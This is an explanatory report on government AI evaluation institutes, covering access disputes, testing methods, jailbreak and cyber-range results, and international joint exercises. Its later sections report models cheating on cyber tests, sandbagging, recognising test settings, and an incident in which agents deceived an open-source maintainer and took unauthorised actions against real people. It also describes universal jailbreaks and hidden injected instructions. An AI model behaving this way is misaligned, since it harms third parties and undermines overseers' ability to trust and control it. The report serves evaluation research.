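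The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, noted that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The company said only that it was working with the US government to widen access. The request would fit the June order, which lets the US government examine models before any other partner. But nobody has confirmed on the record that the request was why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1.

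On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He described weeks of work with the US government and the companies to "retain" access. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

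The only model Narayan named is Google's, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement is weaker evidence about those two companies than it might seem. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra published in December is better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, since the institute had a version without safeguards, but it doesn't show that the institute had the model before release.

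Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had already been out for more than three weeks when the first report appeared. Even a 17-day interruption could take up most of the time testers get with a model before launch.

### The European Union's power to evaluate

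The EU can require access to models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is obeying the rules if the information it has requested is not enough. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

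This does not give the AI Office a right to test every model before release, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Office is in a strong position once a company sells a model in Europe, but it probably still needs the company's consent to examine the model earlier.

### Consent or compulsion

Voluntary agreements are much faster to make than laws. The US centre signed three in May 2026 and updated two others without waiting for Congress. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. But governments and companies can abandon a voluntary arrangement quickly, as the UK institute found in September.

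It is less clear which approach makes companies more candid. A company may say less if it fears a fine, which is the argument for keeping testers separate from regulators. But a company that shares information by choice can leave out whatever embarrasses it. In its November letter, the UK institute warned that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to those limits.

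Compulsion has a clearer advantage when a company disagrees with the testers. In the Lords debate, one member said that the UK institute had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before launch, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The minister confirmed the testing but did not respond to the claim about the release. If the claim is right, the institute's access gave it no say over the release. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a British regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

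If a developer refuses access today, the UK institute can test the public version after release, with its safeguards on. It can also study open models without anyone's permission. In the institute's tests, two recent open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Open models give a rough idea of what the closed models can do, but much too late to influence a release.

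A British law compelling access would help with a reluctant company that wanted British customers. It might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the British government ordered an American company to share a model and the US government told it not to, the company would probably obey the US government. Britain would still benefit from such a law, mainly as a fallback for when agreements fail, but it would also need an understanding with the US government.

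For now, Britain still relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

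## Testing a model and reporting what was found

An evaluation starts with a harm that someone fears and ends with a written claim about a model. The testers make many choices along the way, and a poor choice can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

Testers first describe the harm in enough detail to test for it. "Loss of control" is too vague, so the UK institute (AISI) took one version of it, an AI system copying itself across the internet, and split it into four abilities: obtaining the files that make up a model, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 simplified tests of these abilities. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded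 over 60% of the time. But the models were much better at getting money and computing power than at the later stages. A real system would have to get through every stage undetected, so the 60% result does not mean that AI systems were more than halfway to copying themselves.

The next step is to choose tasks that stand in for the harm, since testers can't let a model attack a real hospital. The easiest to run are questions that a computer can mark, and AISI has more than 280 each in chemistry and biology. Cyber testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A more realistic test is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack step by step.

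Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm itself. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the model did help, but the size of the effect was uncertain.

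These studies need volunteers and time, so testers rely heavily on tasks that need less of both. But a model can pass tests of separate skills without being able to combine them. AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design task but often joined them in the wrong order. A model may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Testers can suspect this when a model does much better on public tests than on private ones. To avoid this problem, the US centre and the company Scale AI kept the 600 questions of a new chemistry test, DualChem, private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

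### Comparing with people, and drawing out full ability

A human baseline helps officials understand a model's score. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. A score of 61% would look mediocre without the experts' score for comparison.

For cyber tasks, the baseline is the time an expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that the institute timed experts on over a third of its self-contained tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few timings for those. The baseline is therefore weakest on the longest tasks, which the institute relies on to measure the most capable models. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, because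 models fail some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. They switch off safeguards if the developer lets them, give the model tools, and connect it to a scaffold, software that helps it plan and carry out a long job. They also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, and the model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

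An institute that tests a model in a hurry will tend to underestimate it. The clearest sign of this is a success rate that is still rising when the token budget runs out. AISI admits that it may be missing the most that models can do, partly because it often can't train them further and doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use.

### Repeated trials: an invented example

A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers repeat their trials. AISI usually has a model attempt each task ten times.

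Suppose a minister asks whether a new model, Larch, could break into the networks of small companies. Testers write 20 break-in tasks, and Larch attempts each one once and passes 10. Its score is 50%, but 20 tasks are a small sample of all those the testers could have written. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of 20 tasks to another, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. Extending about two standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

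The minister may conclude that Larch can do some of these tasks, and that its success rate on similar ones is probably between 30% and 70%. She can't conclude that Larch is better than a model that passed eight, or that half of small companies are at risk. If the testers wrote four times as many tasks, 80 in total, and Larch passed 40, the interval would shrink to about 39% to 61%, roughly half as wide.

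Running the original 20 tasks ten times each would produce 200 results, but from only 20 tasks. Treating all 200 as separate evidence would make the interval much too narrow. AISI avoids this by first calculating each task's success rate. It then measures how much those rates vary and divides that figure by the square root of the number of tasks.

Suppose Larch has a 10% chance of taking over a particular network each time it tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The minister should take a 10% success rate seriously if attackers can easily keep trying. But if the first failure would alert the defenders and get the attacker locked out, 10% is a more useful figure than 65%.

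The 65% figure also depends on the tries being independent. Larch could score 10% on the set of 20 tasks because it always passes two of them and never passes the other 18. An attacker facing one of the 18 would then gain nothing by trying again. A 10% chance on every task would give the same average, so testers need to look at the results for each task.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers attack a model's safeguards in a separate evaluation. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and records how long its experts take to find one. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested.

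AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known trick. The second model took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. An official may conclude that the second model's safeguards would delay many more would-be attackers, since a novice would probably need far longer than AISI's expert.

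The official can't conclude that AI models in general had become much harder to misuse. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. Requests outside biology were often easier to get through, and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

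A test of safeguards can also exaggerate the danger if testers count every forbidden answer without checking whether it is correct or whether a novice could use it. DualChem measures both whether models answer and whether their answers are correct. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses, but the best were right only about 67% of the time.

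In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the UK institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two results involve different kinds of requests, so comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards had improved. Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. Attackers could presumably automate their work too.

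### Writing up the result

A careful report gives the test conditions along with the result. In its May analysis, for example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens for each task and the tasks resembled those in the institute's set. A shorter version, such as "the model can do 16 minutes of hacking", would be misleading because it leaves out the success rate, the token budget and the type of task.

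Testers also have to decide what to leave out. The Trends Report doesn't name models or companies in its results, and it withholds details of the riskiest tasks to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat those tests and have to trust the institute's account. Without names, the report is also of little use to someone choosing between two companies' models.

### What the UK institute found, and how quickly it changed

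The Trends Report brought together two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit people with one to three years' experience. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them, and one had become the first to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

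AISI also measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete half the time, defining length as the time an expert would need. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that it was doubling about every eight months, and thought the true doubling time might be shorter.

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, this time requiring models to succeed 80% of the time. At that rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold under the earlier estimate of eight months. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. Results for software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, implied a similar doubling time of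 4.2 months.

| Measure | Trends Report, December 2025 | Results from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | First model to complete any | Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time |
| Doubling time for length of cyber tasks | About 8 months | 4.7 months, then two models ahead of that trend |
| Software tasks | Over 40% success on tasks of an hour or more | METR's results imply that task length doubles every 4.2 months |
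| Expert time to defeat safeguards | 10 minutes and over 7 hours, for biological misuse | About 6 hours, for hacking tips |

AISI can no longer say precisely how long a task the best models can complete. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Once models pass nearly every task, the upper limit of the estimate depends mostly on tasks that nobody has written. AISI keeps the token limit low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to measure a trend.

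### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI gave Mythos Preview a much harder test in April 2026. The institute had built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

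Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. This uncertainty hardly matters for most policy purposes, because an attacker who can try repeatedly would probably succeed even at 11%. The model was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so attackers who can pay for more tokens might do better.

The simulated company was an easy target. It had no active defenders, and the model started inside the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

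The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part, so its failure was almost no evidence that industrial systems were safe from it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. That increase could easily be chance, but completing Cooling Tower was new.

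Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. This shows that Anthropic's lead was small, but the model could still have been dangerous. The institute also moved on to harder targets, and GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in December were against a hardened network.

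### DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, published a very different kind of evaluation, intended to measure how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from a Chinese company, was behind the best American models. CAISI chose nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, before seeing the results. It then ran the model on rented cloud machines with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

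| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
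| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the benchmarks, but at least 33 points behind on the other three. Two of those three, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model had matched American models about two months old. The larger gaps on private tests may mean the company had tuned its model to the public ones. But the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the three models, which all scored above 90%, so it is unclear from the evaluation how much of the difference comes from tuning.

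CAISI combined the results using a method from school exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between its ability (θ) and the task's difficulty (δ):

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converted abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, and CAISI based its main finding of an eight-month lag on this comparison.

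An official can conclude from these results that the best Chinese model was well behind the best American ones across these subjects, but can conclude much less about how dangerous the models are. The evaluation had one cyber benchmark, for which CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. It included no tests of safeguards or of help with biological or chemical weapons.

Part of the centre's job is to compare American AI with that of adversaries, so readers might suspect it of wanting a particular answer. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good protection against this. CAISI also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour. The model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In an earlier evaluation in 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's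 models behind on both cost and performance.

### Cheating, hidden ability and old results

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities, because passing a test shows that the model has an ability but failing doesn't show that it lacks one. It also warns that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the test tasks, but don't know how well an ability will carry over to other settings.

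Even the lower bound is wrong if the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it analysed had sometimes tried to reach a goal by breaking the rules of a cyber task. Some searched the internet for the answer or tried to extract it from the test software. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

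When a model passes a test, the result is strong evidence only after someone has checked how the model passed. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reads its test records by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results. CAISI, the US centre, says it has built a tool to search its old records for cheating. Testers with early access to a model may not have time for these checks.

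A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and models can do this when told to. For its Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to underperform, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is only mildly reassuring, because the later study of cheating found that models often break rules without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models can also work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name.

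Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models but was less accurate when AISI tried it on a larger model doing a more complicated task. For now, officials should give less weight to a low score on a dangerous ability if the model could detect that it was being tested.

Results also go out of date. AISI replaced its estimate of an eight-month doubling time after about three months, and the new version of Mythos Preview showed that a score can become obsolete without the release of a new model. Some behaviour appears only after long use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. Anthropic had found the model's most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring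 its use inside the company. These are good reasons to repeat tests after release and to state which version of a model each result describes.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK institute had to stop one of its tests, which was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. The developers' cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

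On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that in ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The incident is now record 1633 in the AI Incident Database.

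Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from a single agent pursuing one plan, so it doesn't follow that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times more likely to behave this way.

The testers were partly responsible, because in some runs their faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. The institute doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so the case is poor evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use.

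AISI had a warning from a previous incident, described in the study of cheating it published a week earlier. A model accidentally given an impossible task had used an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The institute secured those systems further but left internet access open in the later test. It has since admitted that it was too slow to reconsider that risk as models improved.

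Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block that access, so testers also need to isolate the test environment.

The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, the US centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and testers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists practices such as giving agents only the access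 they need, restricting them to approved internet addresses, and checking that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting.

These precautions have a drawback, because an agent with restricted internet access may score lower than the same model would if a real attacker used it. The institute now plans to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. This seems right, since the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in a test.

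Most of the institute's cyber evaluations measure what a model can do when told to attack. The July incident raised the separate question of what models will do without being told, which the institute has begun to study in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

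## Working with institutes in other countries

Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, but few governments have staff who can test it. If the institutes worked alone, they would repeat each other's tests, and most countries would have to trust somebody else's results. Results from different institutes can also be hard to compare. In late 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same reading test and got scores ranging from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100, so a minister who saw only one score could have misjudged the model.

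### From Seoul to a new name

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised to form a network, which first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members.

In early December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government announced the name and Britain's new role as the network's coordinator on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

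When the network changed its name, its membership and most of its work stayed the same. It had concentrated on testing methods from the start, and its first joint exercise included school mathematics problems. But members now justify the work largely as a way to build trust so that people will adopt AI, and the new name fits that change.

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it and report how uncertain the results are. They left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. It is surprising that safety institutes left this open, since without such a theory it is hard to say what a score means for public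 safety.

Britain had also promised more detailed guidance later in 2026. The guidance came out in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their results are more useful for learning how to test models than for judging which models are safe.

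| Results published | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages, and hacking ability | Singapore for fraud and data, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

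In the first exercise, the three institutes' mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all of them had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model was allowed to write. Fixing these raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than 60% of the errors in Singapore's first result therefore came from the test, not the model.

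The reading test had a different problem, because each team instructed the model differently. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got the highest score, 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while Britain gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. None of these scores was a mistake, but the American one is a better guide to what the model can do with help, and the British one to what a casual user might get.

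### Translation and AI judges

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. But on privacy, answers in English were worse than those in several other languages, so a good result in English isn't an upper limit on results in other languages.

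Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin instead, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless even if translated accurately.

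The institutes also compared human reviewers with an AI model acting as judge, which is a much cheaper way to mark thousands of answers. The judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For instance, when someone asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model being tested explained the requirements for the hair sample and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

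Vij and colleagues used the human verdicts wherever they differed from the judge's, so the judge's mistakes did not distort the main scores. But those scores come from a single run in each language and, for most languages, only a few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

### Agents, and settings that mattered less than expected

In the third exercise, the institutes gave AI agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

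These figures may make the agents look more dangerous than they were. In some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it refused to help or couldn't use the tools, so the pass rate partly measures how well the agents used the tools.

An agent could also look safe because it lacked skill. One model protected private information better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thought this was because the model was worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a good safety score in a poorly supported language may not last.

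AI judges did worse here than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. One judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Some agents began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for starting the task, while some AI judges passed them because the agents hadn't finished it.

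The hacking part of the exercise tested how much an evaluator's choice of settings affects the results. Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, usually ten times per challenge, and changed one setting at a time. Neither small changes to the instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. On the easier set, that model tried about 142% more distinct commands at the highest temperature than at the lowest, and its average score was about 39% lower.

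Faults in the tests probably also affected the scores. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved many of these challenges another way, so it is unclear how much the faults lowered their scores.

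Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This finding does not hold for stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens less than a year later. Seah and colleagues advise testers to find the point where extra tokens stop helping, instead of copying a fixed limit.

### What the members agreed to standardise

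*Best Practice* (2026), the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the two problems from the first exercise. It recommends that testers comparing models always score them the same way, but allows different instructions and settings in some cases. Testers should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know whether it works better on one model than another, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most each can do.

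Testers who adapt prompts risk tuning them to the test itself. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers explore with two to five questions, use perhaps 70% to 80% of the rest to improve their prompts, and save the remainder for the final score. They should not look at the final group until they have finished tuning.

They should also record the model version, the settings, the code and the company hosting the model, since hosts can run the same model in ways that change its abilities. If an AI model does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its marks. With these records, the three institutes could have found the cause of their different mathematics scores much faster.

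However, the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and it doesn't explain how to interpret the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists other exclusions, including tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and human uplift studies. Most of the UK institute's more worrying findings came from these methods. The members plan to work on agents next, but for now two institutes could follow the guidance and still test a model's hacking ability in quite different ways.

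### Agreements between two countries

Institutes also work in pairs, which makes it easier to handle secrets. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Pairs can also study narrow practical questions. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents doing ordinary office and customer service work would leak sensitive data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

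Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026 under which their institutes will share information about what frontier models can do, exchange research findings and work together on testing methods. The British announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds that they may exchange staff. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists joint research and support for the network among the aims.

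Neither government's summary mentions sharing unreleased models, which Britain probably can't pass on without the developers' permission. Britain's own access is also insecure, as the dispute with Washington in autumn 2026 showed. Afterwards, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

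Australia probably gains more from the memorandum at first. It was still setting up its institute when it signed, and it hopes to draw on foreign expertise while building its own. Britain gets a research partner that had already helped run the network's hacking tests.

Such memorandums can commit governments to little. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) allows the two countries to exchange information, tools and staff, but does not authorise them to share classified information. It provides no money, creates no legal obligations, and lets either side leave with six months' notice. The two governments did agree to write a joint workplan within 180 days, and that plan will be a better sign of whether they intend to cooperate than the signing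 was.

### China's separate organisations

China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua University, rather than a new government agency with its own testing staff.

The Chinese government has put more diplomatic effort into a much broader body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Zeng (2026) in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*. Zeng, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, argues that most existing intergovernmental AI organisations neglect developing countries.

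At the same event, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that he also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put one country's security above that of others. Both accounts appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so they are good evidence of China's official position but weaker evidence of what it will do.

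Sam Daws, an adviser at Oxford University, expects the new organisation to help developing countries build skills, set standards for robots and spread the use of AI, according to the Global Times' *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards*. It therefore doesn't look like a rival network of testers.

### A small group or a broad one

The case for a small group is strongest when the work involves secrets. Companies are more likely to hand an unreleased model to two institutes they know than to ten governments, let alone 193. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also requires knowledge that governments rarely share even with allies. Coordination takes time too. In the third exercise, the institutes had to translate about 1,000 software tools as well as the tasks, and mismatches between the two sometimes made the tools fail.

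The usual argument for broad membership is legitimacy. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes' work to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. She thinks this would produce a more global understanding of what to measure. The network's legitimacy is open to criticism because Kenya is its only African member and it has no Latin American members.

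Broad membership also improves the tests. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and native speakers caught errors that an English-speaking team would have missed. In the second exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, a gap that testing in English would not have revealed.

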